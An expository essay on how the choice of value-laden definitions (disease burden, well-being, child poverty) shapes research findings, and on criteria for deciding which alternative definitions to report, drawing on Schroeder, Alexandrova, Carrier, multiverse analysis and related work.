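# Choosing Which Alternative Definitions to Report Alongside a Research Finding

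## Why one study can give different answers under different definitions

Researchers who measure poverty, health, unemployment or well-being must first choose a definition, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which one to use. The same data may then give very different answers under different definitions. One remedy is to publish the result under several definitions, but the choice of which ones to include can influence what readers conclude.

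The 1996 Global Burden of Disease study, by Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and their colleagues, tried to measure how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. First on its summary's list of "startling" observations was that earlier methods had seriously underestimated mental illness, and that psychiatric conditions made up almost 11 percent of the world's disease burden (the exact figure was 10.5 percent). The philosopher Schroeder points out in *Democratic Values* that the share drops to 5.6 percent if two weightings are removed from the calculation.

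Both weightings are part of the study's unit, the disability-adjusted life year. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in ill health, with each year of ill health weighted by severity on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Quantifying the burden of disease*, Murray (1994) listed four "social choices" behind the unit: how many years are lost to a death at each age, the value of time lived at different ages, the severity of each class of disability, and a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

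Discounting makes a loss count for less the further in the future it occurs. At an annual rate of 3 percent, a healthy year lost ten years from now counts about three quarters as much as one lost today. Age weighting makes a year in early or middle adulthood count for more than a year in infancy or old age. The study multiplied each year lived at age x by a weight of 0.1658 · x · e^(−0.04x), which is zero at birth, peaks at about 1.5 at age 25 and falls to about 0.7 by age 70. Murray's rationale was that the young and the old depend on the adults in between.

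A made-up comparison shows why discounting and age weighting favor mental illness. Suppose a baby dies at birth and loses 80 years of life, and a 25-year-old has depression for ten years with a severity weight of 0.4, which comes to 4 lost years. If all years count equally, the loss from the death is 20 times as large. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the ratio to about 9, because most of the baby's lost years are decades away. Adding age weights lowers it to a little over 6, though the health outcomes are the same in all three calculations.

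Murray and Lopez knew about the effect. They published a sensitivity analysis, which recalculated the results under changed assumptions to see how far they moved. The conditions that moved most were largely psychiatric: major depression, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress. Yet as Schroeder notes, they did not then qualify their headline result. In 2012 they were still citing the attention the study had brought to mental health as part of its legacy.

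The 5.6 percent figure also depends on a value judgment, because it counts every year of life alike, and Schroeder considers the original weights defensible. The study also attributed all suicides to depression, which raised the psychiatric share by an amount Schroeder could not determine. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that the study's 2010 edition, published in 2012, dropped both weightings to make the unit easier to calculate and interpret.

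### Mixed claims

"Burden of disease" has a value-laden definition, meaning that nobody can define it without judging what is good, bad or important. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova coined the term "mixed claim" for findings that rest on such definitions. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgment. The claim about psychiatric conditions and disease burden is a mixed claim. Alexandrova's own examples include the findings that long commutes go with lower well-being, that early learning difficulties have a disproportionate impact on well-being over a lifetime, and that happiness does not always promote well-being.

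Psychologists who publish such findings use one of three conceptions of well-being: a favorable balance of positive over negative emotions; life satisfaction, which is a person's own judgment of how their life is going overall; or flourishing, which covers things like competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Many researchers never consciously choose among these. They use the conception built into the questionnaire they inherited from the founders of their research program.

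The view of well-being that psychologists inherit limits what they can find. Alexandrova observes that a psychologist who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires will never discover someone who is doing well but complains constantly, and one who only adds up emotions will never discover a tortured artist whose life is going well.

Alexandrova sees two dangers in this. Scientists may not notice the value judgment they have made (inattention), or they may build in a view of well-being that the people under study have good reason to reject (imposition). Three rules are meant to guard against these dangers.

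The first rule is to identify the value judgments in methods and measures. Sometimes one sentence in the methods section is enough to reveal them. This is harder with an index of child well-being that combines infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance, because often nobody has defined child well-being. The rule also requires acknowledging that other definitions exist and that the disagreement is partly about values.

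The second rule is to check whether the finding holds under every major conception of what is being studied. If it does, researchers can stop there. The link between income and well-being fails this test. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth promotes well-being depends heavily on the measure.

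When a finding fails the check, the third rule applies, which is to consult the relevant parties. Alexandrova's example is the UK Office for National Statistics, which put its proposed measures of national well-being out for public comment between 2010 and 2012. It ended up with a broad mix of subjective indicators, such as life satisfaction, and objective ones, such as life expectancy.

The 1996 disease study follows these rules better than one might expect. It acknowledged that the weightings were value judgments and included the calculation that the second rule calls for. But it reported the results poorly, giving only one number in the summary.

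### Conditional results

An obvious fix is to include the definition in the finding, which gives a conditional result of the form "if X means D, then the finding is F". The disease study would have at least two such results. Psychiatric conditions make up 10.5 percent of the burden if health losses count for less the later they occur and for more in the middle of life, and 5.6 percent if all years count equally. Someone who rejects the weightings can accept both statements.

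The idea goes back to Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel distinguished appraising, which is endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating, which is judging how far something shows the features a given ideal calls for. A doctor can estimate how closely a patient fits the definition of anemia without judging whether the definition is good. Alexandrova reads Nagel as wanting only estimates in science and argues against turning every mixed claim into a conditional one. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends this conversion but concludes only that it does not *necessarily* lose any knowledge.

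Much of the dispute is about which definition goes into the "if" of a conditional finding. Scientists could use whatever the community they study means by well-being, but Alexandrova answers that people disagree even within one community, and that any way of resolving their disagreement is itself normative. Peters suggests either using the majority's notion or reporting how many people accept each definition. The second option looks better, since choosing the majority's notion is the kind of resolution Alexandrova calls normative.

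Scientists might instead work through all the existing conceptions of well-being. Alexandrova finds it "hard to see why we should stop at these three", given that other traditions have understood well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state, and choosing among them takes a value judgment. Peters replies that a scientist may pick a definition simply because nobody has studied the question under it yet. That is a good reason to start a project, but it gives little help to an author who has already analysed the data under six definitions and has room for two in the abstract.

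Alexandrova's main reason for keeping mixed claims is that scientists have relevant expertise. Value judgments come up throughout a study, even in small decisions of protocol, and scientists learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists hold that attachment is central to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. Researchers on divorce came to see it as a possible opportunity for growth, as well as a loss, because they had followed people afterwards. Alexandrova argues that this knowledge would be wasted if philosophers or democratic bodies chose the definitions and left scientists to find the facts. Peters replies that it need not be, because anyone whose job is to make good value judgments would be doing it badly if they ignored what scientists know.

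Peters seems right that scientists' knowledge about which definitions are sound can still reach the reader, but the conditional itself doesn't convey it. "If child well-being means D, then F" reads the same whether D reflects decades of research on children or an economist chose it for convenience. The reader can get that knowledge only from the choice of which conditionals to print, or from a note beside them.

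Peters also argues that conditional results help against both of the dangers Alexandrova describes. A stated definition is hard to overlook, and scientists who never call one definition the best cannot impose it. Peters then imagines a small scientific elite that studies well-being only under some obscure theory, and says so. The public could fairly complain, on moral grounds for instance, but the results might still be objective. So a paper can report only true, properly labeled conditional results and still leave out the definition its readers care about.

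### Carrier's separate premises and policy packages

Scientists who advise governments face the same difficulty with more at stake. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, starts from the dilemma that value-free advice is mostly useless, because values determine which questions and evidence matter, but advisers who push their own values take over a choice that belongs to the public.

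Carrier's solution is to distinguish presupposing a value from promoting it. An adviser can state a value as a separate premise, for example that overestimating a drug's side effects is better than underestimating them, and work out what follows without endorsing that value. A government can also set the goal and commission scientists to find ways to reach it.

Carrier thinks the worst cases are those in which values are mistaken for facts. In 2006 and 2007 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about whether spending money on the climate now would pay off. Stern used a discount rate of 1.4 percent and concluded that it would, while Nordhaus used 6 percent and concluded that it would not. At Stern's rate, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $50 today, compared with about $5 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus had taken his rate from the interest rates of the time,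 which made it look like an observation. Stern objected that the rate determines how generations share a burden and therefore needs an ethical argument. Nordhaus later made the rate an adjustable parameter and labeled the low setting "Stern-discounting", which is roughly what Carrier recommends.

Carrier also wants advisers to offer several policy packages, each combining facts, risk assessments and a different set of goals. For a dangerous new virus, one package might put public health first, another the economy and another individual liberty. Advisers should make each package coherent and feasible, and state its values and side effects openly. Democratic bodies then choose from this "menu". Carrier predicts, but offers no data to show, that people on opposing sides will find themselves represented on the menu and trust the advice more as a result.

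### Who picks the definitions

Someone still has to choose which packages to offer. Carrier suggests that the range could be even-handed on the whole, but gives no test for telling an even-handed range from a slanted one.

A study can rarely print every version of its results. Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that made a real difference to the results of the disease study. Even with only two options each, ten choices give 1,024 versions of every number. Lay readers can't realistically work out how the choices interact, so they can't work out the versions that are left out. If Murray and Lopez's summary had given accurate results for discount rates of 3, 4 and 5 percent, its readers would still have learned nothing about what happens without discounting.

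The candidate definitions are all those that someone considers reporting, and the reported set is those under which the result is published. Readers see only the reported set. A selection criterion is the rule an author uses to choose the reported set from the candidates, and the value of a list of conditional results depends heavily on this rule. Schroeder proposes that the headline result should follow the values of the public or its representatives, which leaves open which other results to report alongside it.

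There are three main proposals for choosing which definitions to report. Under the published positions criterion, an author reports the definitions that researchers or institutions have already defended or used in print. Under the representation criterion, the author reports the definitions that match the values of stakeholders, meaning the people whom the finding or a decision based on it will affect. Under the coverage criterion, the author reports definitions whose results together span the range of conclusions that the candidate definitions can produce.

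## What adding or leaving out a definition does to the result

Suppose a government starts paying a monthly cash benefit to families with children, and a year later researchers measure how child poverty has changed. They have five candidate definitions of child poverty. All figures in this example are invented.

| | A child counts as poor if | Change in child poverty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
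| A | household income is below 60% of the median (the income of the household in the middle) | −4 |
| B | household income is below 50% of the median | −3 |
| C | the household cannot afford a fixed basket of goods | −2 |
| D | the child goes without several things on a list, such as warm clothes or a quiet place to study | 0 |
| E | the child reports being poor | +1 |

A single benefit could easily produce results like these. Cash raises income immediately, which affects A, B and C. If parents spend the money on old debts, their children may still lack the things on the list in D. Children may also compare themselves with their classmates, and feel poorer if their classmates' families gained more from the benefit.

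If the researchers report only A, B and C, they can truthfully write that child poverty fell on every definition they used. If they add D, on which poverty did not change, they can still write that it did not rise on any definition. If they also add E, on which poverty rose, that claim is false too.

A claim that is true under every definition on a list is also true under every definition on any shorter list taken from it, but it may be false under a definition added later. So adding definitions can only shrink the set of claims that hold under all of them, or leave it unchanged. Claims that need only one supporting definition work the other way, since adding a definition can make "Poverty rose on at least one definition" true but can't make it false.

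Similarly, adding a definition can widen the range of results or leave it unchanged, but only removing one can narrow it. Definitions A, B and C give results from −4 to −2. Adding D raises the upper end to 0, and adding E raises it to +1. Authors who want a precise-looking answer therefore have a reason to leave out definitions that give extreme results, while their opponents have a reason to add strange definitions until the range includes almost anything.

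Alexandrova's check requires a benefit to hold under every major conception. Suppose a benefit holds under A, B and C but not under D. If the researchers count only A, B and C as major, the benefit passes. If they also count D, it fails and they have to consult the relevant parties. Leaving D off the list therefore changes the result and also lets them skip the consultation.

### Counting definitions

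Since a single definition can end unanimity, authors may prefer to count the definitions under which a finding holds. Poverty fell under three of the five definitions, or 60 percent. Suppose someone adds two near-copies of A, with the income line at 59 and 61 percent of the median, and poverty falls by 4 points under each. The count rises to five of seven, or 71 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the benefit.

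| Reported set | Range | Definitions showing a fall | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −4 to −2 | 3 of 3 (100%) | −3 |
| A, B, C, D | −4 to 0 | 3 of 4 (75%) | −2.5 |
| All five | −4 to +1 | 3 of 5 (60%) | −2 |
| All five and two near-copies of A | −4 to +1 | 5 of 7 (71%) | −3 |
| All five and two near-copies of E | −4 to +1 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 |

The near-copies of A also lower the median result from −2 to −3, and the mean from −1.6 to about −2.3. Near-copies of E have the opposite effect, and most definitions then no longer show a fall. The range is the same in all three cases, because repeating a result can't extend it.

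If k of n definitions show a fall, adding m more that also show a fall raises the share to (k + m)/(n + m), which approaches 100 percent as m grows. Fifteen near-copies of A would bring the share to 90 percent. They would be easy to produce, since a researcher can draw the income line anywhere.

Merging the copies before counting requires someone to decide what counts as a copy. A and B both compare income with the median, so they could reasonably count as one definition. That leaves four definitions, two of which show a fall (50 percent). C also depends on household income, and if it is merged with A and B, only one of the remaining three shows a fall (33 percent). So the share can go from 60 percent to 33 percent without anyone adding or removing a definition.

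If 60 percent of the definitions show a fall, that does not mean there is a 60 percent chance that poverty fell, because the five definitions are not a random sample.

Leaving definitions out can move an average just as much. If the authors have room for only three of the five definitions, they can choose among ten sets. A, B and C is the only set in which every definition shows a fall. The median is −3 in three of the sets, −2 in four and 0 in the other three, so authors who know the results before they choose can report either a clear success or no effect.

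### Experts as mapmakers

Printing the alternatives and letting readers decide does not necessarily avoid this problem. Climate policy has a well-developed version of this approach in *Cartography of policy paths*, where Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) describe experts as "mapmakers" and policymakers as "navigators". Ottmar Edenhofer had co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Martin Kowarsch is a philosopher.

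They argue that learning about the means can change people's minds about the goals, so they reject the common view that politicians should set the goals and experts should find the means. In their example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, through carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest route may involve a lot of bioenergy, but growing crops for fuel can raise emissions by changing how people use land, and can affect food prices. Food security then becomes one of the goals, and people may even want to reconsider the 2°C target.

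Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want experts to work out several complete pathways, which resemble Carrier's policy packages. An assessment might describe what it would take to limit warming to 1.5, 2 or 3.5°C, and what each would be like to live with. The experts need to agree only that the description of each pathway is sound. The public then debates the pathways, governments choose, and researchers later study what happened. Their findings inform the next assessment.

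The poverty table lets readers who think poverty means going without things look at D, and those who think it means falling behind other people look at A or B, whatever the researchers believe. The table may also change what readers want to measure. Someone who thought of poverty as low income might learn that incomes rose while children still went without warm clothes, and decide that D is closer to what they care about.

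Edenhofer and Kowarsch recognize that somebody must decide which pathways go on the map, because there are far too many to study them all. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". To limit bias in the selection, they would involve policymakers and other stakeholders and choose pathways that reflect several important and disputed goals.

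This may not be enough. In *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony cites Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen, who argued in 2021 that the IPCC had also acted as a "corridor-maker" by narrowing people's ideas about how to reach emissions goals to a few authoritative routes. Mahony adds the worry that more radical options drop out because they fail the tests of economic models.

### Judgments that stay with the experts

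In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown (2017) object to the mapmaker model itself. They argue that science involves a complex series of judgments "whose complete deferral is unattainable", a passage that Bschir and Lohse (2025) quote in *On Elephants and Octopuses*. Many of these decisions are so technical that taking them away from experts would be impractical and, Havstad and Brown think, undesirable.

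Part of their case is what they call "choice amplification". Hicks explains in a review of *Exploring Inductive Risk*, which contains their chapter, that nobody can find a way through the possible policy pathways without making value-laden decisions. So the experts have already made some of those decisions by the time they hand over a map.

The poverty table has the same problem. To get the −4 under A, the researchers had to decide whether to subtract housing costs from income, how to adjust for household size, whether to assume that parents share their income equally with their children, and whether the poverty line should move if the benefit raised the median. As in the disease study, such choices multiply. If each of the five definitions involves four choices with two options each, there are 80 possible results, and the table shows five of them.

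Some of these decisions involve values as much as the choice of definition does. For example, researchers who assume that families share money equally miss the children whose parents keep it.

*The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice* (Elabbar, 2023) describes a case from the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions. The report's authors wanted to show countries' emissions by where goods are used as well as by where they are made. Over two years and fourteen drafts, with about 300 review comments, they developed seven ways to present the data. The figure that reached the draft summary for policymakers grouped countries by income and showed that rich countries were responsible for considerably more emissions than they produced on their own territory. Grouping countries by region would have brought out other patterns, with other political implications. Governments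 later deleted the figure from the summary.

Each version had its own strengths, so the evidence alone could not settle which to use. Elabbar argues that full disclosure, which here would mean printing all seven, defeats the purpose of a summary, much as a museum that displays everything it owns exhausts its visitors. Honestly explaining why the authors chose one version would not have solved the problem either, because a policymaker who disagreed with the reasons would have needed to know a lot about carbon accounting to work out what the alternative looked like.

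Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that experts could give such an account even if they tried. Many proposals for dealing with values in science assume that people can separate out their values and pass them on, which Winsberg calls packaging them for transfer. If you want to cross a road as a truck approaches and ask a truck expert whether you can make it, the answer depends on both when the truck will arrive and how bad getting hit would be compared with waiting. Experts often can't separate the two, even in their own minds.

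The values involved are also very detailed. Winsberg discusses an old example about whether to declare a belt buckle sound. If the buckle fails in a classroom, the wearer's pants fall down, and if it fails on a mountain, the wearer may die. Whoever certifies the buckle implicitly weighs all such outcomes, and nobody could list them all.

Winsberg's argument seems strongest for the small decisions inside a study and weakest for the definitions themselves. A reader can understand a definition such as "income below 60 percent of the median", reject it and look at another row in the table. Reporting several definitions therefore lets readers make one value judgment themselves, the choice among the rows. But the researchers have still chosen which rows to include and made the smaller decisions behind each number.

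### When handing over part of the judgment helps

Bschir and Lohse share Havstad and Brown's concern but still want experts to offer alternatives. They propose a panel from different disciplines whose members question one another's assumptions and settle some of the value-laden choices. The panel would then offer several recommendations with different priorities, as Carrier proposes, and the government would make the final decision without having to make every earlier choice.

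One case they discuss, taken from the philosopher Stephen John, shows what a second definition can add. In 2021 the UK's vaccination committee advised against vaccinating adolescents against Covid-19. It had counted only the direct health benefits to the adolescents, not the benefits of spending less time in isolation or of spreading the virus less. The government did not follow the advice, and John thinks this was justifiable. If the committee had also reported a result under a wider definition of "benefit", ministers could have seen how much the advice depended on the narrow one.

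*Sisyphean Science* (2023) makes the more general argument that an unattainable goal can still be worth pursuing, because whether it would be good to reach a goal is a separate question from whether it is good to pursue it. The paper is about value-free science, but the same could be true of leaving every value judgment to the reader.

Reporting only some of the alternative definitions can help readers a lot if the researchers choose the right ones, but it can do harm if they don't. Take a reader who cares mainly about whether children go without things. If the researchers report only that poverty fell by 4 points under A, this reader can see that the study used an income measure and may wonder about others. If they report that poverty fell under A, B and C, the reader may well conclude that the definition makes no difference. Reporting just A and D would have been shorter and much more useful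 to this reader.

### The regress

A selection criterion is supposed to help with that choice, but choosing a criterion also takes a value judgment. Suppose researchers have used only A, B and C in print, while the families who receive the benefit say D and E come closest to what they mean by poverty. Poverty fell under all three definitions chosen by the published positions criterion, but under neither of the two chosen by the representation criterion. The coverage criterion calls for at least A and E, the two ends of the range, and the conclusion is then that whether poverty fell depends on the definition.

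An author who picks one of these criteria has to justify it. Perhaps definitions should first survive the scrutiny of other researchers, or perhaps the people affected should have a say in how others describe their lives. These are value judgments too, and any rule for deciding between them would need its own justification, and so on without end. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept something similar when they write that a "meta-narrative", an overall story that organizes the competing stories about policy, is unavoidable. They would revise it after each assessment, so people could correct a bad choice, but they would still have to make a choice.

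The regress would be fatal only if the choice of a criterion were as hard to defend as the choice of a definition. A criterion might be easier to defend if people who disagree about poverty could still agree on a fair way to pick definitions. But once the results of the poverty study are out, everyone can see that the published positions criterion favors the benefit and the representation criterion doesn't, so they are likely to argue about the criteria as they did about the definitions. A criterion is probably easier to defend only if people choose it before anyone knows the results.

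Elabbar, who argues that scientific advisers should distribute knowledge fairly, suggests a more modest way to find agreement. Elabbar answers the objection that people disagree about what is fair by saying that advisers can concentrate on eliminating the failures that every serious account of justice would condemn. In the poverty study, hardly anyone would defend dropping D because its result was inconvenient, or counting income lines at 59, 60 and 61 percent as three separate definitions. Ruling out these abuses is worthwhile, but it doesn't settle whether to include D because families care about it or leave it out because nobody has used it in print.

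A clearer advantage of selection criteria is that they are easier for other people to check. No one can check whether poverty really is low income, but if authors say they reported every definition used in a certain set of journals, a skeptical reader can repeat the search. If they say they covered the full range of candidate definitions and publish the candidates, the reader can recalculate the range. Representation is harder to check, because reasonable people can disagree about whom to ask.

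Stating a criterion can make it harder for authors to choose definitions based on the results they give. If the criterion calls for D, they have to report D even when its result disagrees with the others, and readers can tell if they leave it out. That is a good reason to state a criterion, whichever one the authors choose, but a criterion that is easy to check can still be a bad one. For example, reporting the first three definitions in alphabetical order would be very easy to check but useless.

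## Collecting candidate definitions and ruling some out

Authors need a list of candidate definitions before they can apply any selection criterion. To build one, they can write down every value-laden choice in the study, vary each to see how the results change, keep the choices that alter a conclusion someone would act on, and collect alternatives for those. They then have to rule out candidates that duplicate others, measure something else, or measure the right thing badly. They may also rule out a few as morally unacceptable.

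### Listing the choices and varying them

Most people's first list of candidate definitions is too short. Articles about the disability-adjusted life year, for example, tend to mention no more than four value choices. Schroeder's *Value choices in summary measures of population health* describes at least eight, including how to group diseases. The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study listed cancers by site, and lung cancer ranked highest of them at 22nd, but cancer would have ranked first overall as a single category.

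Setting the severity weights involves four choices: what kind of survey question to ask, whether to treat paraplegia in the mountains as the same condition as paraplegia in a city full of ramps, whom to survey, and whether to use people's ratings from before or after they adapt to a condition. Counting these separately, rather than as one choice, brings the total number of choices to eleven.

Schroeder uses a deliberately strict test, counting a choice only if the researchers made it for value-based reasons. A hypothetical economist's 3 percent discount rate doesn't count if the economist used it only because a textbook equation did. An unweighted count of life years is also value-free under this test if the researchers only meant to count them. Schroeder compares this to measuring an apartment, which doesn't imply that closet space is worth as much as kitchen space. But a health ministry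 that uses the unweighted count to set its budget is treating every year of life as equally valuable.

Asking whether people with different values would make a choice differently is a wider test, and it works better for collecting definitions. It identifies choices that nobody noticed making. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) found such choices, including software defaults, in all three published studies they re-analysed in *Making Uncertainty Visible*.

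The quickest way to see which choices matter is to change one at a time. For ten two-way choices, this takes 11 runs, including the original, while testing every combination takes 1,024. An eleventh choice would double that to 2,048, and some choices have more than two options. For instance, researchers can value health states with at least three types of survey question.

Testing changes one at a time can miss combinations that would alter the decision, though. Suppose the government in the child poverty example will keep the benefit if poverty fell by at least 1 point. Under definition C, the fixed basket of goods, it fell by 2 points. Subtracting housing costs from income shrinks the fall to 1.4, and no longer assuming that families share money equally shrinks it to 1.3. Neither change alone affects the decision, so an author who tests them separately will drop both from the list. If the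 author makes both changes and their effects add up, the fall is only 0.7 points and the benefit ends.

Often the effects can't simply be added together either. In the earlier comparison between an infant's death and ten years of depression, the ratio of the two losses was 20 with neither discounting nor age weighting. Discounting alone lowers it by about 11, and age weighting alone by between 5 and 6. Subtracting both amounts would leave a ratio of about 3, but applying both adjustments gives a little over 6. Multiplying the proportional changes would have come close in this case, but the author has to calculate the ratio with both adjustments to find that out.

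Testing every pair as well would catch both problems. Ten choices make 45 pairs, bringing the total to 56 runs, though this could still miss some three-way effects. Running every combination may also be affordable. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents produce 1,755 estimates for ten published studies, which took hours of agent time and tens of dollars per study.

Once authors know which choices matter, they can look for more settings for each, and it helps if someone else does part of this work. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the alternatives and another discards the invalid ones before anyone has an estimate. But in their pilot, 150 agents analysing the same stock market data tried a narrower range of approaches than human teams had, so people will probably need to add to an AI-made list.

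### Bundling settings into positions

Readers can't use 1,024 results, and many of the combinations don't match anyone's view. Authors can shorten the list by grouping settings that follow from the same principle.

The 1996 disease study contains a good example. Murray thought that the same health problem should not count for less because it happened to someone worse off, and this settled three choices:

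- **Life expectancy.** A woman who dies at 40 loses the same number of years in Kigali as in Paris, even though women in Kigali can expect to live less long.
- **Several conditions at once.** Two conditions with severity weights of 0.2 add up to 0.4. The usual alternative formula gives 0.36, which would make going blind count for less in a population that already had more disability.
- **Local conditions.** Paraplegia has the same weight everywhere, with or without ramps.

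Someone who wants to measure the health people actually lose could reasonably choose the opposite setting each time, which makes two positions instead of eight combinations.

Bundling can exclude combinations that experts have reason to use. The 2010 edition, for example, kept a common life expectancy but switched to the formula that gives 0.36, because the researchers thought it more accurate. An author who allowed only the two pure positions would have excluded this combination. So before dropping a mixed combination, authors should check whether anyone has a reason for it.

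Readers also can't tell which setting in a bundle changes the result. Authors can find out by starting from each position and changing one setting at a time. With two positions and ten choices, this takes 22 runs.

### Rivals, duplicates and bad measures

Statisticians have a similar problem with methods. In multiverse analysis, researchers run every analysis they consider defensible on the same data to see how much the results vary. This goes wrong when many of those analyses are not defensible. Five choices with two options each give 32 analyses, and if one option is better in each choice, only one of the 32 uses the better option every time.

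Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) demonstrate this in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* with simulated data on 300 people, in which they set the direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20. They analyzed the data using every combination of 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect across the 1,216 analyses was only 0.01.

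They then removed the options they had reason to think were worse, which left two groups of six analyses. The effect was between 0.14 and 0.16 in one group and between −0.04 and 0.01 in the other. The groups differed in whether the analysis controlled for fatigue. Controlling for fatigue is correct if inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue, but a mistake if fatigue results from both.

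Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices into three types:

- **Type E (equivalent).** The options should give the same answer apart from chance, so researchers can analyse them together.
- **Type N (non-equivalent).** Some options are better justified than others, for example because they measure the thing more accurately. Researchers should usually drop the worse ones, or else analyse them separately.
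- **Type U (uncertain).** The options may well differ, but nobody knows enough to say which is better. Researchers should explore them separately.

Type E carries over easily to definitions, since it covers near-copies such as poverty lines at 59 and 60 percent of the median.

Type N applies only partly to definitions. Del Giudice and Gangestad judge a measure's validity by how closely it tracks what it is supposed to measure. This test works for comparing two questionnaires about whether children go without things, but it can't show that going without things is a better definition of poverty than low income, because that dispute is about what the measure should track.

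Such disputes look more like Type U, but more evidence may never settle them. The fatigue question has a true answer that an experiment might reveal, whereas people can know everything about a family's circumstances and still disagree about whether it is poor. Value-laden definitions therefore seem to need a class of their own:

| Relation between two candidates | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
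| Near-copies | Poverty lines at 59% and 60% of the median | Keep one |
| One is a worse measure of the same thing | A single question instead of a 25-item questionnaire | Drop the worse one |
| Different quantities | Illness that began this year and illness people have this year | Give each its own name |
| Evidence could show which is better | A questionnaire and an observation of behavior | Keep both, separately, for now |
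| People disagree about what matters | Low income and going without things | Keep both, separately |

The single question is a realistic example. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that about 80 percent of the variation in scores on one 25-item well-being questionnaire is signal, compared with 14 percent for a single item. Yet a well-known multiverse analysis of teenagers' technology use included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being scales.

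To tell whether two definitions are rivals or measure different things, it helps to ask whether their supporters would contradict each other. If a benefit lifts families above an income line but they go without as much as before, people who define poverty by income will say the benefit reduced poverty, and people who define it as going without things will deny it. Counts of new illness and existing illness measure different things, since anyone can accept both.

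Deciding which count to call the "burden of disease" is a value judgment. The 1996 study counted new illness to highlight current trends, and the 2010 edition counted existing illness to show who needs services now. An author could reasonably include both if the labels make the difference clear.

Some cases will remain unclear. A child's own report of being poor, for example, could be a rival definition of poverty or a measure of feeling poor. Linde and colleagues had similar trouble deciding whether several machine-learning algorithms were equivalent. They eventually treated them as equivalent and published their reasons, while admitting that others might object. It seems safer to keep doubtful definitions at this stage, since authors can still drop them later.

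Removing candidates can also make a finding look more secure. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) examines whether larger research teams produce less disruptive work. It narrowed 320 analyses discussed in the literature to 60 judged equally plausible. The results became much more consistent, and 58 of the 60 showed a statistically significant negative effect. The consistency is reassuring only if the discarded analyses were bad, so researchers should give their reasons for discarding analyses before they see the results.

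### Ruling out definitions on moral grounds

Schroeder describes two ways to clean up the public's values before scientists use them. "Filtering" removes politically illegitimate values, such as racist ones. "Laundering" corrects values that are unrefined or that rest on false beliefs about the facts.

Suppose members of the public propose that a study of a drug's side effects should question black patients' reports of pain but not white patients'. Schroeder argues in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* that the researchers must refuse. If the proposal comes from a false belief about biological differences, laundering, which corrects such beliefs, may be enough to remove it. If people still support the proposal after learning the facts, filtering removes it.

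Schroeder rejects two broader grounds for exclusion. The first would let scientists reject any value they strongly disagree with, but the reason to refuse the pain rule is to protect black patients, not the scientists' consciences. The second would let scientists reject any value that is a grave moral error. They disagree about what counts as one, so their own values would again influence what they exclude. A famous research group might also have to reject a value that an obscure group could accept, because the famous group's work would do more harm.

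Schroeder would exclude only values that conflict with the foundations of democratic authority. A majority has authority because citizens are equals, so it can't use that authority to deny their equality. This rules out racist, misogynistic and similar values, but little else. Schroeder accepts the uncomfortable result that scientists committed to democratizing science could not overrule a public that cared little about animal welfare.

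The definition of sexual assault is a harder case. Schroeder mentions researchers who might classify non-consensual kissing as sexual assault or place it in a broader category of sexual misconduct. Someone might prefer the narrower definition to reserve the term for the gravest acts, or because they think women's complaints are trivial. Only the second reason is misogynistic. It therefore makes more sense to filter reasons than definitions, and an author should probably keep a definition if at least one acceptable reason supports it. An author could probably rule out a definition that excluded husbands' assaults on their wives, since it is hard to think of a reason for it that treats women as equals.

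Disability weights are a good test of laundering. Schroeder describes a newly blind person who thinks blindness is terrible because they can barely get around their apartment, but who changes their mind after learning to do most things without help. Laundering could correct a belief that blind people can never manage alone. But Schroeder also describes a violinist who loses some hearing, gives up the dream of a solo career and settles for a regional orchestra. The violinist's later, more contented rating may hide a real loss. Neither the earlier nor the later rating has to contain a factual mistake, so laundering can't rule either out and both should stay on the list.

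### Badano's public-reason test

Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that political decisions need "public reasons", which people with different religions and philosophies could all accept. Badano, in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries of the Political*, extends this duty to scientists who advise governments. Their values have to meet three conditions:

- **They are political.** An adviser can defend them without relying on a religion or a complete philosophy of life. In a review of genetically modified crops, the belief that such crops pervert the natural order fails this condition. The worry that a few corporations could gain too much power over agriculture passes.
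- **They have reasonable foundations.** They treat citizens as free and equal, and society as a fair system of cooperation.
- **They have a reasonable order of priority.** Basic rights, liberties and opportunities come before the general good.

The third condition can settle questions that look purely technical. Badano discusses data showing that universities retained 41 percent of the women and 47.2 percent of the men on their science and engineering faculties. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold, and another gives 0.047. Badano says advisers should treat the gap as significant, because missing a real inequality of opportunity is worse than spending public money on an unnecessary program.

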